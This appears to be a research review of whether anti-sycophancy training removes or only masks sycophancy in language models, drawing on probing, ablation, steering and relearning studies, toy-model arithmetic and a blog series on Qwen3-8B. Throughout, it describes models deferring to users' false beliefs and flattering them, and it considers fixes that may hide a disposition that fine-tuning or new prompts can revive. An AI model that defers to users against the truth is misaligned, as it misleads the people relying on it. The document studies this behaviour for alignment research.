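Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a testable claim in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They propose that fine-tuning might slightly transform an unwanted capability, delete it, or amplify the use of a different one. In one test, they take a small transformer that counts one letter in a string, say "a", and fine-tune it to count "b" instead, on strings in which the two counts always differ by the same amount. If there are always two more b's than a's, the model can get every training example right by counting the a's and adding two. They call this added step a wrapper, because the old counter still runs underneath it.

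In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning rarely did more than add a "wrapper", a small change on top of the model's existing capabilities. Pruning a few weights or neurons could restore the old capability, and further fine-tuning revived it within a few steps. However, most of these models were small and performed artificial tasks. Jain and colleagues also count a capability as present if a linear readout at some layer gives the right output, even if the model doesn't use that capability. The pruning and revival results are therefore better evidence for masking than the readout results.

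Other work suggests that a fix can change little inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues reduced sycophancy in two Gemma models by fine-tuning only the 3% of neurons that best predicted it, and matched or beat the best existing methods on four benchmarks. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that training GPT-2 against toxic language barely changed any of its weights, and concluded that the old capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

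A penalty for drifting from the reference model might discourage deeper changes. DPO contains such a penalty implicitly, and GRPO has an explicit one. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which grows as the new model comes to favour responses that the old model found unlikely. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO spread tiny changes over all the layers of their model, while Jain and colleagues, who trained without a penalty, found changes in a few specific places. This is only a conjecture, and a doubtful one, since the penalty, like the rest of the loss, puts no price on internal changes that leave the outputs the same. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty at all. But the old capabilities also survived in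 the experiments without one, so the case for masking does not depend on it.

Another argument comes from work on training models to refuse harmful requests. Language models tend to continue in line with what they have already written, so even a model that hasn't had safety training would go on refusing once its reply opens with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that the later tokens then contribute little to the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's weights, so most of the learning happens at the first few tokens. The same could happen with corrections. If a reply begins "Actually, no", a sycophantic model may well go on to name Canberra as Australia's capital without further training, so the training might change little beyond the opening.

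Pandey makes the most direct case about sycophancy, calling it "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap" in aligned models. In this account, the same small set of attention heads registers a false statement whether it stands alone or comes from a user, and training against sycophancy reduces the model's agreement with false statements but leaves these heads' signal intact.

The signal that survives in Pandey's account marks a statement as wrong, which is different from a tendency to defer. Silencing these heads in one model made it much more sycophantic. Pandey's evidence shows most directly that knowledge of the error survives training. Whether the tendency to defer also survives is a separate question, though Pandey suspects that prompts could bring it back by restoring the path to agreement.

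### Changed: the fix reaches the hidden states

A model computes its outputs from its hidden states, so if it answers the same prompt differently after training and its output layer is unchanged, at least the last hidden state must have changed. This applies to Pandey's own training runs, which adjusted only weights inside the attention layers. Training can literally change "only the outputs" only when it changes nothing but the last layer, as in the toy readout fix.

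Someone who believes in masking can reply that this kind of change is trivial, and that what matters is whether training changed the mechanism behind the behaviour. The toxicity work shows how hard that is to decide. The tiny weight changes that Lee and colleagues measured added up to a consistent shift in the hidden states, which kept the model out of the regions that trigger toxic words. One could call this a bypass, since the triggers are still there, or an internal change, since the hidden states are different. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which examined four models, argues that dampening a few "toxic neurons" is not enough to explain the improvement, because this explanation assumes that toxicity sits in a small part of the network.

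Defenders of the second view therefore ask which properties changed and by how much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to make them useful and aligned. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in both, and the base model's direction could still steer the post-trained model. The refusal direction was different, and the base model's transferred poorly.

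In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the direction for sycophantic lying was further from the directions for other falsehoods in chat models than in their base versions. They first asked models science and mathematics questions without any cue, to learn what each model would answer by itself. They then added a biography of a user with relevant expertise who preferred a particular answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to it. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements detected this sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

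The two findings are compatible because the general direction for truth can stay in place while the representation of sycophantic lying moves away from it. However, neither study isolates a fix for sycophancy, since both compare base models with fully post-trained models. Ying and colleagues suggest their result may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their result shows that post-training can reorganise the relevant representations, but not that training against sycophancy does so.

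The gender studies support the idea that the data matter, since scrubbing the biographies made gender much harder to read in RoBERTa and subsampling them did not. Training time may matter too. If alignment training resembles the training of Luo and colleagues' small models, a fix might mask a tendency at first and remove it only after much longer training.

### Badly posed: a readable signal is no sign of failure

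Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model replies that many people think so but the capital is Canberra. To write this, the model has to represent the user's belief and the fact that it is false. Because the fix worked, both should be readable in the model's hidden states.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) state the underlying idea in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*: "To suppress a concept, the model must first represent it." They told models to avoid a subject, for example to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes detected the forbidden concept more strongly than in prompts that never raised it, even though the researchers kept only replies that obeyed the instruction. They interpret this as a gap between behaviour and representation. But a model needs to keep track of what it must avoid in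 order to follow such an instruction, so we would also expect this result from successful compliance. The study tested instructions in a prompt rather than training, so it can only illustrate the argument.

The probing literature adds a more general reason for caution, which is that a probe's success depends partly on the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always have label 17. A language model has no reason to encode these labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

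$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}.$$

They tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling.

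*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control because its random task gives each word one fixed label, while in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* points out that the control suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. This limits its use for sycophancy, which depends on a claim, a user's opinion and a reply. Barez and colleagues still describe the control in their 2026 review.

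Selectivity does not solve the problem of correlated properties either. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) probed representations that did not contain a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as it should be. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation grew, because the probe could use the main-task feature instead.

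Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read by erasing them from its last hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

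| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, untouched | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction at all. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly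 more than removing random directions, which lowered it to 57.5%.

An experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* comes closer to a data-level fix. It trained models on natural language inference with only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes then recovered tense from the simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full dataset, starting from random vectors cut accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. Pretraining can therefore leave a property readable by probes even when later training gives the model no use for it.

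Truth directions may show the same gap between encoding and use. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that separated true from false across all their datasets, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. For reasons like these, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

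### What should be absent after a perfect fix?

The comparison with gender bias works well for the training data, where both fixes make a cue uninformative, but less well inside the model, for three reasons.

One difference is where the information comes from. The word "nurse" does not specify gender, so if its vector leans towards "she", the lean comes from associations in the training text. A user's opinion, by contrast, is stated in the prompt, so a probe that recovers it may show only that the model has read the prompt.

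The tasks also require different information. A system that predicts jobs from biographies does not need to represent anyone's gender, but a chatbot often needs to represent what a user believes, because it cannot explain a mistake it has not detected.

The faults also differ. A stereotype can be a property of a single vector, such as the position of "nurse" on the female side of a gender direction, whereas deference is a link between the user's opinion and the model's answer. This link may exist only in the weights, where a probe trained on hidden states cannot measure it directly.

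After a perfect gender fix, the vector for "nurse" should not lean toward either gender, so Gonen and Goldberg's clusters were a sign that the fix was incomplete. After a perfect sycophancy fix, the model should still represent the user's opinion, but that opinion should no longer affect its verdict on a factual claim. However, what a user says is sometimes evidence, as when a patient describes a symptom, and the model should still give that some weight.

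The biographies that Orgad and colleagues studied are a closer parallel than the word vectors, because the text often made a person's gender explicit. Their decisive test was retraining the top layer, not probing for gender.

### Three things that may persist

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different things as one:

- **Knowledge of the truth** is the model's ability to tell that Sydney is not the capital. It should survive, since a model without it could not correct anyone.
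- **Recognition of what the user wants** is the model's ability to tell that the user believes in Sydney and would like to hear it confirmed. It should mostly survive too, because a tactful correction depends on it, though it also gives any remaining tendency to please something to work with.
- **The disposition to defer** is the tendency to let the user's wish decide the answer. This is what the fix should remove.

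In the earlier toy model, $h_1$ holds the truth, $h_2$ holds the user's opinion, and the output layer's weight of 2 on $h_2$ is the disposition to defer. The readout fix is complete by this standard because it sets that weight to zero. The encoding fix leaves the disposition in place, even though it makes the model's representations look cleaner when probed.

A masked version of the same model would keep the weight of 2 and add a component that writes $h_3 = -2h_2$ whenever a prompt resembles the training data. The score becomes

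$$h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

For a false claim that the user endorses, the score is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, and the model correctly rejects the claim. On an unfamiliar prompt that does not trigger the new component, $h_3$ is 0, the score is +1, and the model agrees with the falsehood. A probe for the user's opinion has an AUROC of 1.0 on both this model and the readout-fixed one, so the probe's AUROC can't be used to distinguish masking from a successful fix. Ablating $h_3$ does distinguish them, because it restores deference in the masked model and has no effect on the readout-fixed one.

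The third view therefore narrows the original question to whether the disposition to defer survives the fix. Probes may still help if they target something closer to that disposition, such as whether the model is about to give in to the user. A well-repaired model rarely gives in, so it provides few examples for training such a probe. Researchers would have to train the probe on the model before the fix and then apply it to the repaired model.

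Relearning tests are similarly hard to interpret. Restoring one weight makes the readout-fixed toy model sycophantic again, so deference might return quickly even after a perfect fix. The fair comparison is with how quickly deference appears in a model that knows the truth and recognises the user's opinion equally well but has never deferred. The test by He and colleagues on unrelated reasoning data is more informative because such data do not teach deference. If deference returns anyway, masking is the more likely explanation.

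The table sets out what each view leads one to expect after a fix that has improved the outputs.

| Test | Masked | Changed | Badly posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Truth and the user's opinion are as readable as before, and probes from the old model still work. | Readability shifts by an amount that depends on the data and method, and old probes may lose accuracy. | Both stay readable even after a perfect fix, so the result says little about success. |
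| Causal interventions | Removing a small added component brings deference back. | The components that used to cause deference have lost much of their effect, and no single removal restores it. | This is the main test: changing the represented opinion should not alter a factual verdict, but changing the represented truth should. |
| Steering | The old sycophancy direction still produces agreement at about its former strength. | The old direction is weaker, or the behaviour now follows a different one. | Successful steering shows that the model can still agree, not that it tends to. |
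| Relearning | Deference returns quickly, perhaps even after training on unrelated data. | Deference returns more slowly, at a rate closer to that of a model that never had it. | Training on sycophantic examples may restore deference quickly even after a perfect fix, but unrelated data should not. |

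## What probes find after anti-sycophancy training

Testing these predictions starts with finding where in a model a user's opinion takes effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for this in seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models also got wrong when the user gave no opinion, so some of the agreement was due to ignorance rather than sycophancy.

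To follow the conflict inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point. This gives each option a score $l$ at each layer, which they rescaled to

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l)}{\max(l) - \min(l)}.$$

For example, if options A to D score 2, 5, 1 and 3, then B gets 1, D gets 0.5 and C gets 0. In the first ten of the model's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt was neutral, but the user's answer did if the prompt included the user's opinion.

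Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model first reaches the right answer and then drops it. But they also note that the correct answer never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion. In their causal test, copying hidden states from neutral runs into opinion runs cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying them the other way raised it to 47%. This doesn't show whether the model reaches the right answer first, because they copied the states at the last layer, where the hidden state already determines the score of every possible answer.

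*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Llama model with a better control. In some prompts the user stated a wrong opinion. In others the user gave no opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of two options, moving the correct answer from D to B, for example. Either change can make the model switch from D to B, but only the opinion does so through deference. Patching in hidden states from the original run began to restore the old answer at layer 17 after a letter swap, but at about layer 12 after an opinion. The opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases the retrieval. This fits the curves of Wang and colleagues better than an override does.

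The pattern may also depend on model size. Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts on which a model resisted the user's error with prompts on which it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two kinds of prompt peaked at layer 19 of 26 and then shrank by more than half, which is consistent with late layers overriding what earlier layers had computed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, with no sign of such an override.

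### A direction that marks the user's mistake

Unlike either of these groups, Pandey compared a model before and after a fix. The interpretation of the results depends on how Pandey built the direction. Every prompt had the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with questions from TriviaQA. X was wrong in half the prompts and right in the other half. The direction is the average hidden state over 200 prompts where the user was wrong, minus the average over 200 where the user was right, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies.

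Pandey calls this the sycophancy direction, but it is calculated without the model's reply. In both halves of the comparison, the user states a belief and asks for confirmation, so anything the model encodes about pleasing the user should largely cancel out. In the earlier toy model, a user who endorses a false claim gives the hidden state (−1, 1), and one who endorses a true claim gives (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−2, 0), so the user's opinion cancels and only the truth coordinate remains.

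To find which attention heads produce this direction, Pandey ranked them by how much each head's average contribution to the hidden state differs between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right. A second ranking used plain statements that the model had to judge true or false, a task Pandey calls "lying" although the model is only judging what it reads. Pandey kept the top $\sqrt{N_h}$ heads from each ranking, rounded up, where $N_h$ is the number of heads in the model. If the rankings were unrelated, the two sets would share about one head.

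In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same. Across twelve models from five companies, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap seems to depend on the task requiring a judgement of correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another factual task that required this judgement, the overlap in Gemma stayed at 13 of 15, but it fell to 5 of 15 with a task that did not.

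Pandey also tested agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction they wrote was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. This would be expected if the original direction marks errors, because opinions about taste can't be factually wrong.

### The same heads after alignment training

Meta released Llama-3.1-70B and later Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained base but newer post-training. Pandey treats the pair as a natural experiment. The last row of the table shows how much agreement rose when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the hidden states.

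| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's false belief | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with the true-or-false task | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Agreement fell by more than 90%, but the heads changed little and the direction had a larger effect. Pandey concludes that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit.

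But the larger effect doesn't require masking. In the original toy model, the score for a false claim that the user endorses is −1 + 2 = 1, so the model agrees. Deleting the truth coordinate raises the score to 2, and the model still agrees. After the readout fix, the score is −1, and the same deletion raises it to 0, so the model no longer rejects the claim. Removing the error signal has a larger effect on the model's answer after a complete fix because the model has begun to act on that signal. The effect is also larger in the masked version, where the score again goes from −1 to 0, so Pandey's test can't distinguish a complete fix from masking.

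The table also contains some evidence of a change elsewhere in the model. With the direction removed, Llama-3.1 agrees with about 49.5% of false beliefs and Llama-3.3 with about 30.5%. That 19-point gap is more than half of the original 35.5 points, so the newer post-training must have done something besides strengthening the response to this one signal. But it changed many things at once, so nobody can attribute the result to a particular dataset.

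Pandey also compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a version that other developers had further trained with DPO. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the two rankings of heads barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. The overlap thus stayed the same whether training greatly reduced or greatly increased sycophancy. It also appeared in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had received no alignment training. The shared heads therefore look like a general feature of language models and a poor measure of how sycophantic a particular model is.

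### A fix with a sham control

Pandey's own training runs isolate the effect of the data better. They used 1,000 preference pairs built from TriviaQA. The preferred reply disagreed and gave the correct answer when the user was wrong, and agreed when the user was right, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everyone. A sham version used the same prompts but picked the preferred reply in each pair at random. Both versions trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, a common technique called LoRA.

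The probe in this experiment learned to distinguish prompts in which the user is wrong from prompts in which the user is right. Pandey then applied it, unchanged, to true and false statements that didn't involve a user. This transfer between two tasks in one model tests whether the model represents a user's error in the same way as any other falsehood.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
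| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe transfer before training (AUROC) | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| After sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |
| After training against sycophancy | 0.836 | 0.648 |

Pandey had decided beforehand to treat changes of up to 0.05 as equivalent to no change, and both results fall within that margin. Gemma's score dropped by 0.026 after the real training and rose by 0.002 after the sham training, but the confidence intervals overlap.

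The sham control is most useful when the score moves, because it can then show whether the anti-sycophancy signal or fine-tuning in general caused the change. Here the score barely moved, so the more pressing doubt is whether this probe would have detected a change at all. A training run that deliberately damaged the model's error detection would have shown how far the score can fall, but Pandey did not include one.

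Training did change the effect of removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral. Before training, removing it increased what Pandey calls the lying gap, the difference in how the model handles true and false statements, by 11%. After training, the same removal reduced the gap by 18%. In Gemma, the reduction after training was 54%, but Pandey reports no matching baseline. In Mistral, at least, a small DPO run barely changed the probe score but did change how the model uses the information the probe detects.

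### Error detection or a drive to agree?

Pandey's finding that something survives training is credible for the models tested, but its significance depends on what survives. In the most informative experiment, setting the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging plain statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model use its knowledge of the error when it replies, which an honest model needs to do. If they carried a drive to agree, silencing them should have made the model agree less.

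Chen and colleagues raise the same objection. They argue that Pandey found these heads by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". They instead compared prompts with and without an opinion and found a different set of heads, in the layers before the model retrieves its answer. Probes could read the user's preferred answer from these heads, but not the correct one. Silencing a few of them in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on neutral questions. Chen's heads are much closer to what a fix should change, but the study did not test whether anti-sycophancy training changes them.

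The error-detection account does not fit every model. In a related test of six models, silencing the shared heads shifted scores in the same direction for Gemma and four others, but in the opposite direction for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had agreed with every false belief in the test, and silencing the heads cut its agreement by 61 points, so the heads seem to support deference in that model.

Pandey also silenced every attention head in Microsoft's Phi-4 and then restored a single shared head. With only that head working, the model agreed with 41% of false beliefs, compared with 1% when intact. However, a model with only one working attention head can barely process the question, so its agreement may have little to do with deference.

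In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this partly to backup components that take over. The claim that the circuit still matters at this size therefore depends on the results of removing the direction and of patching.

Models may yield to users for reasons other than a drive to please them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions the models normally answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert, textbook or lookup tool than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference to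 how much the user's false belief swayed it.

Shapira and colleagues then pruned a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, but Opus 5 also followed credible sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A fix that leaves such weights in place may preserve a general ability to learn from the prompt, which the model needs when a user supplies a fact it doesn't know.

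### Probes that predict when a model will give in

A probe for deference needs labels that come from the model's own behaviour. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked models a question, challenged each correct answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and recorded whether the model gave in. In Gemma-3-4B, probes separated the two outcomes with up to 99.6% accuracy. The directions they found had little in common with directions for truth. Some also steered the model poorly despite high probe accuracy, which is another case where a probe can detect information that has little influence on behaviour.

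The different labels may also explain why Pandey's result seems to conflict with that of Ying and colleagues, who found that truth probes detect sycophantic lying less well in chat models than in base models. Pandey's labels record whether the user is wrong, while those of Ying and colleagues record whether the model changed its answer to suit the user. Post-training could easily change how the model represents giving in to the user without changing how it represents the user's error. This explanation is simpler than Pandey's, which is that ordinary probes pick up features specific to one task, while differences between averages isolate what the tasks share. Pandey's explanation is also doubtful because the appendix describes Pandey's own probe as an ordinary logistic regression.

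The most detailed attempt to follow a behaviour-based probe through several fixes is one developer's study of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* (JNK234, 2026) is the first in a series of blog posts in which the developer made the model sycophantic, repaired it by different methods and probed each result. The developer put 817 factual questions into prompts that pressured the model, for example by citing a professor, and had it generate 3,236 flattering replies. Fine-tuning on these replies raised the model's sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. The score combines tests of whether the model agrees with false claims, gives in when challenged, and flatters the user. The fine-tuned model praised one user for mistakenly saying that the pharynx connects the mouth with the stomach.

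Each probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the model was about to give a sycophantic reply, as judged by a larger model. The posts use such probes in two ways:

- An **own-model probe** learns from the hidden states of the model under test. It shows whether that model's sycophantic and honest replies are predictable from its own states, in whatever way it now encodes them.
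- A **transferred probe** learns from the deliberately sycophantic model, and the developer then applies it without retraining to another model. It shows whether the old direction still predicts which prompts will make the new model give in.

How clearly a model encodes the difference between giving in and holding firm is separate from which direction it uses to encode it. After anti-sycophancy training, a model could encode the difference very clearly but along a new direction. A probe trained on that model would then score high, while a probe transferred from the original model would score low.

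*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a later post, reports the main comparison, which tests three repairs on 500 prompts in which the user states a wrong claim. For two of the repairs, a 72-billion-parameter model revised the sycophantic answers according to a written list of principles, or constitution. In supervised revision, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the revised answers. In constitution-graded DPO, it learned to prefer each revised answer to its own sycophantic original. The third repair used GRPO with a reward model trained to score honest replies higher.

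| Model | Sycophancy | Transferred probe, average over layers | Own-model probe, best layer | Position of best layer (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.256 | 0.661 | 0.789 | 22 |
| Made sycophantic | 0.447 | – | 0.853 | 3 |
| Supervised revision | 0.348 | 0.738 | 0.845 | 21 |
| GRPO | 0.169 | 0.651 | 0.731 | 33 |
| Constitution-graded DPO | 0.166 | 0.701 | 0.877 | 35 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.523. All the transferred probes did significantly better than chance, but the transferred probe also scored 0.661 on the untrained model, which had never received the sycophancy training. The above-chance scores therefore don't show that every repair left the sycophantic representation behind. The developer suggests that the training amplified a direction that Qwen3-8B already had, or that the probe picks up features of the prompts. For example, it might partly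 detect hard questions, on which any version of the model is more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

GRPO scored about the same as the untrained model, so the transferred probe provides no evidence that anything from the sycophancy training survived GRPO. Supervised revision had the highest transfer score and also left the most sycophancy in the model's behaviour. The developer's explanation is that imitating good answers never directly penalises the bad ones.

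Constitution-graded DPO produced the best behaviour and the highest-scoring own-model probe, which scored higher than the one for the model trained to be sycophantic. The developer interprets this to mean that training concentrated a direction and then pointed it towards honesty. As a check, the developer removed the probe's direction from each model's hidden states and trained a fresh probe on what was left. The fresh probe reached at least 92% of the original score in the other four models, but only 81% after constitution-graded DPO (0.713, compared with 0.877). Most of the models seem to encode the distinction redundantly, and the constitution-graded DPO model less so.

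The sharp probe may simply be detecting how the reply will open. It worked best at the last layer, where the hidden state at the end of the prompt directly determines the reply's first word. A model trained to prefer careful revisions to flattering originals may well open its honest and sycophantic replies differently. The developer acknowledges not testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

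A model can behave well even if a probe can still read the concept of sycophancy in its internal representations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an example in OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during its ordinary DPO stage. A penalty on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy from rising, but a newly trained probe could still read the concept afterwards.

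### Figures that move between runs

An earlier post, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, covers two other methods related to DPO. SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model, reduced sycophancy to 0.176. IPO, which uses a different loss, reduced it only to 0.281, slightly above its level before the model was trained to be sycophantic. Yet IPO was the only method after which the old direction had gone, with the transferred probe falling to chance level (0.538). Its own-model probe also scored highest in that run, averaging 0.931.

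Results for the same method changed considerably from one probing run to the next:

| Measurement | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, transferred probe | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| GRPO, transferred probe | 0.665 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, own-model probe at its best layer | 0.660 | 0.731 |
| GRPO, layers where the own-model probe beat chance | 7 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

The runs used different prompts or different versions of the sycophantic model, and the developer has since lost the original version. Ordinary DPO's score changed by 0.107 between runs, more than the 0.087 gap between the best and worst repairs in the main comparison. The ranking of methods is therefore unreliable, apart from GRPO's low transfer score, which appeared in both runs. GRPO's own-model probe later beat chance at most layers, which contradicts the description of GRPO as having left almost no readable trace.

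The transferred probe has another weakness, which more prompts would not fix. The labels come from each model's own replies, so after a successful fix they depend on the few prompts where the model still gives in. A low score could mean that the old direction is gone, or only that the remaining failures are of a different kind.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) show in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* how large this second effect can be without any retraining. They trained one probe on cases where a model accepted a false claim and another on cases where it abandoned a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each probe scored above 0.9 on its own kind of sycophancy but only 0.61 or 0.70 on the other kind. In Gemma-3-12B, the probes transferred well, scoring 0.87 and 0.91. The drop in transfer between kinds of failure can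 be as large as any drop that the blog series attributes to a repair, but whether it occurs depends on the model.

### Scores against their controls

The table compares each repaired model with the control from its own study. The control is sham training for Pandey's probe, which detects the user's error, and the untrained model from the same run for the blog series.

| Fix | Score after the fix | Control | Difference |
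|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Mistral-7B (Pandey) | 0.836 | 0.843 | −0.007 |
| DPO on Gemma-2-2B (Pandey) | 0.648 | 0.676 | −0.028 |
| Ordinary DPO on Qwen3-8B, first run | 0.677 | 0.611 | +0.066 |
| Supervised revision on Qwen3-8B | 0.738 | 0.661 | +0.077 |
| Constitution-graded DPO on Qwen3-8B | 0.701 | 0.661 | +0.040 |
| GRPO on Qwen3-8B | 0.651 | 0.661 | −0.010 |

A difference near zero has opposite meanings in the two studies. In Pandey's, it means the model detects a user's error about as well after the fix as before. This finding is the better supported of the two, and it is consistent with the persistence of the shared heads in Llama-3.3. It is useful if the goal is for the model to correct its users, but it isn't evidence that an internal preference for agreeing with them has survived.

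In the blog series, a difference near zero means that the old sycophancy direction predicts the repaired model's behaviour no better than it predicts the behaviour of a model never made sycophantic. A small difference remained after imitation and both kinds of DPO, but the probe detected none after GRPO. The series' significance tests compare each score with chance, not with the untrained model, so it is uncertain whether differences of 0.04 to 0.08 are real. The developer's relearning test is stronger evidence than the probes that ordinary DPO masks sycophancy in this model.

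The untrained Qwen3-8B is also an imperfect control, because it already had a sycophancy score of 0.256. Subtracting its result removes the deference the model already had and leaves only what 3,236 flattering replies added. In a released chatbot, the deference that developers want to remove comes from pretraining and earlier alignment training, and they have no version of the model without it for comparison.

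## Training on outputs compared with training on activations

If data-level fixes change only a model's outputs because their losses depend only on outputs, a loss on the hidden states should be better at changing its internal representations. Consistency training allows a fairly direct test, because researchers can apply it to either outputs or activations with the same prompts.

*Position* (2026) states the aim of consistency training as an invariance. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a prompt, and $g$ a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a user's guess. The model should then satisfy

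$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The training target is the model's own response to the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to write reference answers. The method therefore assumes that the model behaves well without the cue.

### One prompt pair, four losses

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a sum. The clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5". The cued prompt adds "A math expert usually answers (B)." to the start.

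Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the outputs. The original model answers the clean prompt, say with (A), and supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that answer after the cued prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\mathrm{cued}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

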